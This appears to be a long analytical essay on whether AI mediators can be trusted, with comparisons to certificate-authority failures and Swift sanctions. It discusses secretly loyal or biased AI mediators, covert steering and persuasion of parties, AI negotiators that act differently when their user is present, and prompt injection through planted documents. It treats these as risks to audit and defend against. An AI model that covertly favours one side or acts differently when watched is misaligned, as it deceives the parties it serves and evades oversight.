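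No one appears to have documented a secretly loyal mediator. Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers have trained demonstration models whose loyalties went undetected in audits that looked only at the models' answers. The nearest public case is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended, which would make it undisclosed favouritism rather than a planted loyalty. The effect on users whose answers drew on Musk's views was the same whether or not xAI intended it.

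### What an audit would need

One obvious way to audit a mediator is to check whether similar claims win less against its owner, its payer or its frequent users. But results also vary a great deal for legitimate reasons, which makes bias hard to detect. In the investors' cases that Egan and colleagues studied, awards had a standard deviation of 60% of the amount claimed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ bias)² cases in each of two groups. With that standard deviation, a bias of 8 percentage points requires about 880 cases per group, and a bias of 4 points requires about 3,500.

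Few services could supply that many. Colvin had only 1,213 awards from five years of employment arbitration at one of the largest American providers, which California law required to report its cases. If those awards varied as much as the investors' did, there were too few to reveal an 8-point tilt reliably. Even with enough cases, companies that settle their worst ones will look favoured when they aren't. A fair comparison therefore requires assigning cases at random, for example between the mediator under audit and an independent one. Mediators would be harder to audit than arbitrators because confidentiality covers both the proposals that parties rejected and the terms they signed.

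AI makes a much better audit possible. Egan and colleagues remark that the ideal way to compare two arbitrators would be to have them decide identical cases. A human mediator can't forget a case and hear it again, but an auditor can give an AI system the same file twice and change only which firm pays the fee. This removes most of the variation between cases. If the difference between the two proposals has a standard deviation of 10 points, the auditor needs about 15 pairs to detect a tilt of 8 points and about 200 to detect one of 2 points. The auditor can also write the cases, and so know that the bags cost 40 euros and are worth 100.

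Detecting a small tilt can still take many runs when the answers are erratic. The study by So and Imas included 5,757 successful runs. About 2,500 of them were relevant to the comparison between the chief executive and the auditor, and the result was marginal. Judging by its p-value, reliably detecting a difference that small would have taken around 8,700 runs. Such runs are cheap for anyone with access to the system, so access is the greater obstacle. An auditor of the system has to test the version that real parties use, with the operator's actual instructions, and repeat the test when either changes. The test files must also look real enough that the system doesn't treat them as a test.

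A bias that operates only in certain cases is the hardest to find by comparing average results. Suppose a mediator shifts results by 8 points in favor of one client, and that client accounts for 1% of its disputes. The average tilt across all its disputes is 0.08 points, and an auditor would need almost nine million disputes from this mediator and as many from an independent one to detect it. An auditor who suspected the mediator of favoring that client could find the same tilt with about 880 of the client's cases and as many for comparison, or with a few dozen paired files that carried the client's name.

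## Whether the parties can notice a mediator steering them

An auditor can run the same case through an AI mediator twice, but the parties see only one version of their own dispute. The consent argument still relies on them to recognise and refuse bad proposals. How hard that is depends partly on how the mediator steers them.

### Four ways to steer a dispute

A mill sells a bakery 10,000 euros' worth of flour. The flour is damp, so the bakery won't pay. Both firms expect a judge to award the mill half the bill, and a trial would cost each of them 2,000 euros. The mill would therefore accept anything over 3,000 euros, and the bakery would pay anything up to 7,000. Their mediator secretly favours the mill.

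The mediator can choose which options the parties see. She lets the bakery choose between paying 6,800 euros now, paying 6,900 in two instalments, or paying 6,500 and promising to buy from the mill for another year. The bakery picks the one it likes best and may feel it chose freely, although nobody mentioned paying 5,000.

She can relay the mill's position selectively. Its owner has told her that he is ready to go to court but would take 4,500 euros if paid this month. She tells the other side only that he is ready to go to court, which is true.

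The mediator can choose how to frame the terms. She can describe a payment of 6,800 euros as nearly a third off the bill, or as 6,800 euros for flour that the bakery threw away.

Finally, she can persuade the bakery directly. She sends it a long, confident message about moisture tests and past rulings, and convinces it that a judge would award the mill 8,000 euros. The bakery is now willing to pay up to 10,000 euros.

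A mediator can get the bakery to pay much more than a trial would cost by persuading it or by relaying information selectively, for example by not passing on the owner's admission that his roof leaked. Framing and a narrow choice of options can't raise the payment that far. But an honest mediator would also withhold the admission if the owner had made it in confidence, so the bakery can't tell whether a mediator who kept quiet was biased or respecting a confidence.

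### Speaking to each side alone

A negotiator can try all four methods, but the other side expects it and discounts what he says. A mediator is more credible, and she can also tell the two sides different things. Suppose she tells the bakery that a judge would award 7,000 euros and tells the mill 3,000. The bakery will now pay up to 9,000, and the mill will accept anything over 1,000. The range of possible settlements has doubled, and she can steer the firms to almost any point in it. She might do this with good intentions, because it makes a settlement more likely.

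Private messages give a sender an advantage even over listeners who know her method. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) describes a seller who advises three buyers separately. If the product is good, she recommends it to all of them. If it is bad, she always recommends it to the most trusting buyer, half the time to a more cautious one, and one time in a thousand to a sceptic. Each buyer still does best by following her advice. If each sale brings in 1 before costs, she expects to earn about 0.9 from a bad product.

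If the sceptic reveals that she advised him not to buy, the others know that the product is bad, and her expected earnings fall to about 0.002. She can prepare for one such leak by sometimes advising buyers against good products too. This preserves about a quarter of what she would have earned from the bad product, so buyers who share her advice with each other reduce her advantage but don't eliminate it. Mediators routinely speak to each side alone, whereas American courts, as Haghtalab and colleagues remark, strictly prohibit a prosecutor from speaking privately to jurors.

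The bakery and the mill could catch their mediator steering them by comparing the forecasts she gave each of them. But to catch her relaying information selectively, they would have to tell each other what they had told her, including the 4,500 euros and the leaking roof. They would also lose the secrecy that the honest mediator's plan for the loading bay depended on. As a compromise, they could share her opinions about the law but keep offers and admissions secret, which would expose contradictory forecasts but not bias in the options she chose.

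### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The results below show how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

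| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

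The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also had little idea when a partner was making things up. The correlation between their suspicions and the share of false claims was almost zero (0.05).

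In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Parties to a dispute should be harder to persuade. They know their own business, they have more than £1 at stake, and an opponent is arguing the other side. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced negotiators or in-person conversations, and they warn that the results might differ in either case.

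But the bakery's director knows about flour but not about what judges award, and the mediator only needs to change his view of the judge. He may also be less on guard with someone who claims to be neutral than with someone arguing for a policy. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That matters a great deal in an election campaign, but a settlement binds the bakery once it signs. The size of the effect in mediation is therefore unknown, and it would be unwise to assume it is small. Limiting an AI mediator to short, slow messages is a simple precaution, since such limits removed nearly a third of the effect in these experiments.

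### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

The closest test to mediation involved no attempt to steer anyone. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 225 groups of three to discuss how to divide real donations among charities. Each group held one discussion with an AI facilitator that summarised, one with an AI that stepped in when reasoning was weak, and one with no facilitator. Neither AI significantly increased agreement. But compared with having no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 points less of the budget when the AI summarised and 5.5 points less when it stepped in on weak reasoning.

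Transcripts suggest that the facilitators often made unusual proposals more prominent by restating them. The analysis was exploratory, but both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing two facilitators on nine charities. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although it didn't make their shares of the conversation more equal. An AI mediator that suggests many trade-offs, as Hale and Gratch's did, has even more opportunities to influence which ideas the parties consider.

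Deliberate steering is also hard to notice. In the bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues, AI assistants promoted a random fifth of the books. Only 22.3% of customers reported any bias, although most of those who did could identify a promoted book. When the assistants were told to hide the promotion, 14.6% of customers reported bias. These assistants still got 40.7% of customers to choose a promoted book, about twice the rate expected by chance. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A mediator could describe a settlement she disliked in the same way.

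Salvi and colleagues also warned some customers and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored." Of these customers, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who were not warned. The difference was not statistically significant.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a chatbot swayed people less when they saw its instructions, but not when it was only labeled as AI. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added little because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, and moved by only 6.3 points.

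This raises doubts about a rule in the European Union's AI Act that since August 2026 has required providers to tell people they are talking to an AI system. An earlier experiment with written messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), also found that labels had no significant effect on persuasion.

A mediation service could publish its mediator's instructions, but half of the effect remained after people had read them. This method also relies on an honest operator, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. If the bias comes from training, the instructions may contain no sign of it.

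### Parties who manipulate the mediator

The parties can also steer the mediator. The mill's owner may bluff that he would never take less than 6,500 euros, an old trick that also works on human mediators. Research on AI judges, which are language models that score or compare pieces of work, suggests that an AI mediator may have further weaknesses.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI judges changed their verdicts because of the order of the answers, their style or their supposed source. The judges gave more credit to work labelled as an expert's. Appeals to authority raised scores even when the judges had instructions meant to counter them, and new scores shifted towards earlier ones. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. Framing may affect AI more than people. *Anchoring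 Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites a study of moral decisions in which framing shifted language models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%.

These biases are hard to correct because they vary between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that several models preferred padded answers, while a Claude model preferred shorter ones. An operator could swap the order of the two sides' submissions, but in one set of deliberately tricky examples, swapping reduced three models' accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Most of this research concerns judges of written answers, so it shows what to test in an AI mediator but doesn't measure how biased one would be.

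A party could also plant text in a document that the AI system mistakes for an instruction from its operator. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a report on AI agents that traded goods for the company's employees, names this attack, known as prompt injection, as a risk of such markets. In arbitration, the other side receives the document and can object, but in mediation it may never see a document submitted in private. The operator can reduce the danger by having the system treat submissions only as evidence and by having someone else inspect them for hidden text, but some attacks may still succeed.

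### Transcripts, experience, advisers and delegates

Defenders of mediation can reply that the parties don't have to rely on their own instincts. A transcript lets the bakery check the mediator's factual claims afterwards, which is useful because people are bad at spotting false claims during a conversation. But it doesn't show what she left out, and to find that, somebody has to read both sides' private conversations with her.

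Repeated use of a mediator mainly protects frequent users, and the bakery may have only one flour dispute in ten years. The bakery also can't tell much about whether it was steered from how satisfied it is, since the groups that Parisi and colleagues studied liked the facilitators that shifted their donations.

An independent lawyer could tell the bakery that a judge would probably award 5,000 euros, not 8,000. This advice is the best protection against persuasion, but it wouldn't reveal that the mill would accept 4,500. The lawyer may also cost more than the 2,000 euros the bakery would save by settling at 5,000 instead of going to trial. An AI adviser would be cheaper, but it would protect the bakery only if it didn't share the mediator's biases.

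An AI delegate could read every long message without tiring and check each claim before replying, but its owner then has to judge the delegate. Anthropic tested this with 69 employees, whose AI agents bought and sold their belongings in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, a random half of the employees had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.06 for the weaker and 4.05 for the stronger on a scale where 4 was neutral.

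Twenty-eight employees had the weaker model in one market and the stronger model in the other. They then ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a small pilot among colleagues, with no mediator. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar disadvantage in simulated sales, where buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more.

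*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that AI negotiators behave differently when their user is present, so a user who sits in on a few negotiations may misjudge how the agent behaves in the rest.

### Testing a secretly biased mediator

None of these experiments gave a mediator a hidden preference for one side of a dispute. Researchers could do so with the flour case. Pairs of participants would play the bakery and the mill, each with private information about its side, and keep some of the money they saved or won. A computer would randomly assign each pair either a neutral AI mediator or one secretly instructed to favour one side.

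Four biased versions of the mediator would each use one method: limiting the options, relaying information selectively, framing or persuading. A fifth would have the hidden aim but no instructions on how to pursue it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly compares models told to use manipulative tactics with models given only a covert goal.

The researchers should measure the settlement and the participants' suspicions separately. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes a 150-person trial of an independent monitor for chatbots, does this because people may notice manipulation and still go along with it. After settling or giving up, participants would say whether the mediator had favoured anyone and whether they would use it again. They would receive a small reward for answering the first question correctly. The neutral group's answers would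 show how often people suspect a fair mediator.

If settlements had a standard deviation of 800 euros, reliably detecting a shift of 200 would take about 250 disputes in each group, counting only those that settled. Six groups would require at least 3,000 people, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. Participants would have to consent to a study that withheld some information and learn about the bias afterwards, as in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on AI advisers with hidden incentives.

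Suppose bakeries paid 600 euros more with a biased mediator than with a neutral one, and 25% suspected the biased mediator while 22% suspected the neutral one. The right to refuse would then have done little to protect them. If most noticed the bias and refused, the right would have worked, but more disputes would have ended in a trial, so the researchers should count those costs too. They could then test safeguards by giving further groups a transcript, an adviser, an AI delegate or the mediator's instructions. A useful safeguard would bring the average settlement back towards 5,000 euros without making people as suspicious of the neutral mediator as of the biased one.

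## What certificate authority failures show about concentrated trust

An experiment like this could measure how well the parties protect themselves in a single dispute, but not what happens when millions of people depend on the same few intermediaries and one of them fails. Certificate authorities, the companies whose prices Szabo complained about, have a long public record of such failures.

### How a browser decides that a website is genuine

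Suppose a customer orders a cake on a bakery's website and types in her card number. Someone who controls part of the network could divert her to an identical copy of the site and steal the number. Her browser therefore requests a certificate from the site, a short file stating that a cryptographic key belongs to the owner of that web address. The site must also prove that it holds the key.

Anyone could write such a file, so a certificate authority has to sign it. The authority first checks that the applicant controls the address, then adds a digital signature that any browser can verify but only the holder of the authority's secret key can produce. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature comes from an authority in its root store, a fixed list that usually comes with the browser or the device.

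The authority vouches only for who controls the address. It doesn't judge whether the bakery is honest, and the customer has probably never heard of the authority.

### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries and issued certificates for the Dutch government and private customers. In 2011 it hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate a break-in. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011, when someone got into the company's public web servers. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), found outdated and unpatched software on those servers.

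The eight computers that issued certificates were in a highly secure room and had no direct connection to the internet. But the intruder worked from one machine to the next and reached them on 1 July. They belonged to the same Windows network, so one fairly weak password gave access to all of them.

The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's routine check should have caught it, but the check wasn't working until 19 July. Over the next eight days the company found and cancelled more than 300 false certificates, and its staff believed they had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

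DigiNotar's staff had missed a certificate for Google's sites because the company's records didn't show it. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale against people in Iran. The attackers probably corrupted the directories that translate web names into network addresses, sending people who wanted Google to a fake version of it. They could then have read those people's email and stolen their passwords.

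The victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar's own server whether the certificate had been cancelled. The server returned "good" for certificate numbers it had no record of, as the technical standard allowed. It did this more than 650,000 times, for about 298,000 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of people affected is less certain, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

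On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had received from Google Chrome, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. If the attackers had impersonated the bakery instead, or if their victims had all used other browsers, the attack might have gone on much longer.

DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days by then, and the mass interception began more than two weeks after it found out. If it had disclosed the break-in at once, browser makers could have stopped accepting its certificates before most of the harm. But disclosure was likely to ruin the company. The Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting it by early September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

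Honest customers lost their certificates too. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some for Facebook, Skype and the CIA, but it couldn't rule out others because DigiNotar had stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. Some customers couldn't leave quickly. The Dutch tax administration was still using DigiNotar certificates, with extra precautions, after DigiNotar cancelled most of the others in November.

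### Why more authorities meant more risk

The false certificate worked against Google because the basic system let any authority on a browser's list vouch for almost any site, including sites that weren't its customers. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare warns in its post *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that a single rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

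Suppose a browser accepts 100 authorities, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year. The chance that all of them stay secure for the year is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 39%. With ten authorities it would be about 5%, and with one, 0.5%. These figures are invented, but any small risk grows this way when a failure at any one authority is enough to cause harm.

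In the paper bag example, a competing printer protected the bakery from a bad price. Competing authorities may also keep the price of a certificate down, but each one gives attackers another way in. Competition also does little to reward care, because a site owner who pays extra for the most careful authority is still exposed to the least careful one.

Adding an authority would lower the risk instead of raising it if a browser required signatures from two authorities that the site owner had named in advance. If each had a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of break-ins at both in the same year would be 1 in 40,000, assuming the two fail independently. Counting separate systems can overstate security, since one password opened all eight of DigiNotar's servers.

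### Public logs and shorter lifetimes

The DigiNotar breach motivated a system called Certificate Transparency. Several independent organisations keep public logs of certificates, and many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that it appears in at least two logs. The owner of a web address can search the logs and find any certificate for it that she never requested, although the system doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false one.

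A case from 2025 shows both the value and the limits of the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates covering 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare had not requested any of them. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

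Outsiders could find the certificates because Fina had logged them. One outsider, Zhang (2025), listed them in *Incident Report* on a public mailing list on 3 September 2025, and Fina had cancelled them all by the next day. But the first certificate was by then more than 18 months old. Cloudflare sells a service that alerts customers to certificates of this kind, yet its own monitoring had missed these, and its staff mishandled two earlier reports. The discovery also involved some luck. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require a log entry, so a dishonest authority could have left the certificates out of the logs.

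A shorter lifetime limits the damage from a false certificate that nobody finds. The false Google certificate was valid for two years and would have expired in July 2013, while Fina's certificates were valid for one year. But shorter lifetimes also make site owners return to an authority more often, so they are affected sooner if it goes out of business or refuses to serve them.

### The power to withdraw trust

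Browser makers can also drop an authority from their lists. They dropped DigiNotar after a break-in, and Symantec and Entrust because of how they ran their businesses.

Symantec's brands included VeriSign, the market leader when Szabo was writing. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was poor. The problem became public in January 2017, but Google scheduled the final removal of Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates for October 2018 to give websites time to replace them. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, from Chromium, the software project behind Chrome, describes the removal as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec agreed to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

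Most browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within about a week of the public warning. They had a more urgent reason to act than with Symantec, since attackers were using DigiNotar's certificates at the time. But Symantec's size mattered too, because a widely used intermediary is harder to punish. Removing Symantec overnight would have broken many honest websites.

In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust blamed a misreading of the industry's rules in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), and said that its attempt to fix the problem had caused further errors unrelated to security. Cloudflare reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also stopped accepting Entrust's new certificates, and that Entrust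 turned to another authority, SSL.com, to keep supplying its customers.

Google's policy requires each authority to provide Chrome's users with more value than risk, and Google decides whether an authority does, so it didn't have to prove that Entrust had harmed anyone. A company can override Google's decision on its own computers, but an authority that sells to the general public needs the browser makers' approval.

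The repairs therefore moved power from many authorities to a few browser and device companies. These companies don't always trust the same authorities. Microsoft's list included Fina, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not, so a user's exposure depended on a list she had probably never looked at. On iPhones, Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's list.

A browser maker is one of Hurwicz's guards, with no obvious guard above it. In the Symantec and Entrust cases, Google gave reasons and relied on publicly reported incidents, so outsiders could judge whether it had been fair, but the technology doesn't require browser makers to do either.

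### Where the comparison with AI mediators fails

All these repairs depend on somebody being able to check a certificate. Cloudflare, for example, knows whether it asked Fina for one. But in the dispute over damp flour, the biased mediator could get the bakery to pay 6,800 euros without the bakery knowing that the mill would have taken 4,500. No fact would contradict the higher figure, since both firms prefer it to a trial and an honest mediator might have proposed it.

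A public log of settlements would breach the parties' confidentiality and still wouldn't reveal the bias in any one of them. A log could record which model and instructions the mediator used, and an auditor could then test that version on paired cases. The test would provide evidence about the mediator's average behaviour but wouldn't prove that a particular settlement was unfair. A browser maker that wants to remove an authority can point to specific certificates that broke the rules, whereas anyone with the power to remove an AI mediator would often have to rely on statistics that the operator could dispute.

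Mediators are safer in another respect, because a corrupt mediator mainly harms people who use her or are affected by the agreements she arranges. The bakery loses nothing if a mediator it has never hired takes bribes from someone else's supplier. Adding more mediators therefore gives the bakery more choice without exposing it to a new risk from each one.

That advantage could disappear if AI agents came to rely on registries to identify each other. A mediator needs to know that an AI delegate really acts for the bakery. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. They warn that an organisation loses control over safeguards as its agents move from its own systems to the open internet. If every agent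 accepted credentials from any registry on a long list, a careless registry could let an impostor negotiate in the name of a bakery that had never dealt with that registry. Letting each registry vouch only for its own members would avoid repeating the browsers' mistake.

### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Having a choice of mediators also helps less if their models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

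Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be error. But a claimant who tries several AI services in search of a different opinion may likewise get the same unfavorable answer from each.

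Recent models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better, in cases where the right choice was known. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from competing companies, and each was wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, a second judge would also be wrong in about 8% of the cases that the first got wrong. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which implies that the second judge was wrong in about 60% of those cases.

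Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n judges with an average correlation of r. The results below come from the same 400 pairs of answers. The open-weight models in this experiment, which anyone can download and run, were small.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
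|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the weaker models doubled the amount of independent evidence, because they made different mistakes from the strong ones. Including them produced the most accurate vote on a second set of questions about safety, but not on this set. Anyone assembling a panel of AI mediators would face the same choice between accuracy and independence.

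Shared errors would matter most where models are often wrong, as they still are on some legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when answering in its own words. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and some of the others didn't exist. Access to legal databases might reduce these errors, but a bakery that checked one model's forecast against another's could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

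When models forecast real events, their errors can be more closely correlated than those of the three judges from competing companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. These models are older, and some of the correlation may come from events that would have surprised anyone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, the group's error rate may level off above zero however many models are added.

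These experiments cast doubt on the idea that competing AI companies would supply independent opinions, though none of them tested mediators or whether models share a bias towards one side of a dispute. A hundred human mediators who misjudge the law on damp flour will probably err in different directions, so some bakeries will pay too much and others too little. But if the leading models all overestimate what a judge would award the seller, bakeries everywhere will tend to pay too much.

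Switching to another supplier might not help either. Website owners could replace a Symantec certificate with one from any other accepted authority, and it would work just as well. A mediation service that discovered the error about damp flour could switch models just as easily, but the new model might make the same error.

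## Governments that command central intermediaries

A firm that distrusts its mediator can look for another, but the government of the country where a mediator operates may be able to read what the parties told the mediator or order it to stop serving one of them. Governments have done both with the network that carries banks' payment messages. In 2026 the US government also restricted access to two AI models that a mediator could have run on.

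### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can gain power from a network it didn't build. A bank choosing a messaging service wants the one that other banks already use, so each bank that joins gives the next one more reason to join. The banks only want cheaper payments, but together they create a hub that nearly all of them need.

A state with authority over the hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

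To watch other countries through a hub or cut them off from it, a government needs a hub that is hard to avoid, legal or physical control over it, and the laws and agencies to use that control. States that share control may have to agree before using it. The oil market has no such hub, because buyers can turn to many sellers. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off.

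### How governments used Swift

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks but holds no money. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) describes how 239 banks founded it in 1973, when many European banks feared having to depend on a system owned by Citibank. By 2020 more than 11,000 institutions used Swift, and it had no major competitor.

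In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for Swift's records. Swift refused, arguing that it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena, and Swift complied. Refusing would have been especially hard because Swift kept a copy of its records in Virginia. At first the Treasury received every message from a given period, but its later demands were narrower. The public learned of the arrangement only in 2006, from American newspapers.

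Under a 2007 agreement with the European Union, the United States could use Swift's data only against terrorism and keep it for at most five years. Swift also separated European from American traffic, which Cipriani and colleagues say put the European traffic beyond the reach of American surveillance. But the Americans could still ask for European data, and Farrell and Newman describe how senior officials, including Hillary Clinton, pressed the EU to let the programme continue. The EU agreed to transfer data, and its leading politicians quietly approved as long as the Americans shared what they learned.

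Governments have also had Swift disconnect banks.

| Year | Banks | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Iranian banks, including the central bank | The EU prohibited Swift from serving them, under American pressure |
| 2017 | North Korean banks | Belgium barred Swift from serving some; Swift dropped the rest a week later |
| 2018 | Iranian banks again | The United States threatened Swift with sanctions; the EU opposed the move |
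| 2022 | Ten Russian and four Belarusian banks, with subsidiaries | The EU prohibited Swift from serving them, in consultation with its allies |

Swift calls itself neutral and says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions. As a Belgian company, it has to obey EU law, but it has resisted pressure when no law compelled it to act. It refused to drop Myanmar's banks in 2004, and it answered calls to disconnect Israel and Russia with a public statement insisting on its neutrality (Swift, 2014).

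That explanation fits 2012 and 2022, but EU law didn't require Swift to disconnect Iranian banks in 2018. Swift said it was acting for the stability of the financial system. Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision 'in the interest of stability'* notes that Swift didn't mention the American sanctions due to return that Monday. Swift may well have been right about stability, since sanctions on Swift itself could have disrupted payments everywhere. But this also means a government able to threaten the whole network can make it drop a few members.

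Farrell and Newman thought the United States might struggle to act alone if the EU firmly opposed it, because Swift is based in Europe. In 2018, however, a US threat was enough to make Swift comply.

### What happened to the banks, and who left

Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, measured how sanctions affect banks' access to correspondents, the banks that handle payments for other banks in a foreign currency or country. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, 87% of the banks in their data had a dollar correspondent before sanctions and 28% afterwards. For euros, the share fell from 85% to 22%. Banks that could still make dollar payments typically needed about a third more steps to reach their main trading partners. These figures cover financial sanctions in general, so they don't isolate the effect of losing Swift.

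Banks in Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan that no government had targeted also lost dollar and euro connections, probably because foreign banks feared that they would be next or found the checks too expensive.

These governments and banks had good reason to look for alternatives. Russia built its own messaging system after the threats of 2014, and more than 400 banks have joined it, most of them Russian or from other former Soviet republics. China started its system for broader reasons, and it had 1,280 participants by January 2022. But China's system handled only about 0.3% as much payment volume as Swift, and most of its transactions still used Swift's network. France, Germany and Britain set up a channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but hardly anyone used it.

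Later figures show larger changes where sanctions were heaviest. In 2021 the shortest payment route from a bank in Belarus to a foreign bank was almost never in yuan. By 2025 it was in yuan about 20% of the time, more often than in dollars. Iran has adopted a Chinese alternative to Swift, according to Semafor's *Yuan’s growing clout undermines Washington* (2026). But outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of the shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point.

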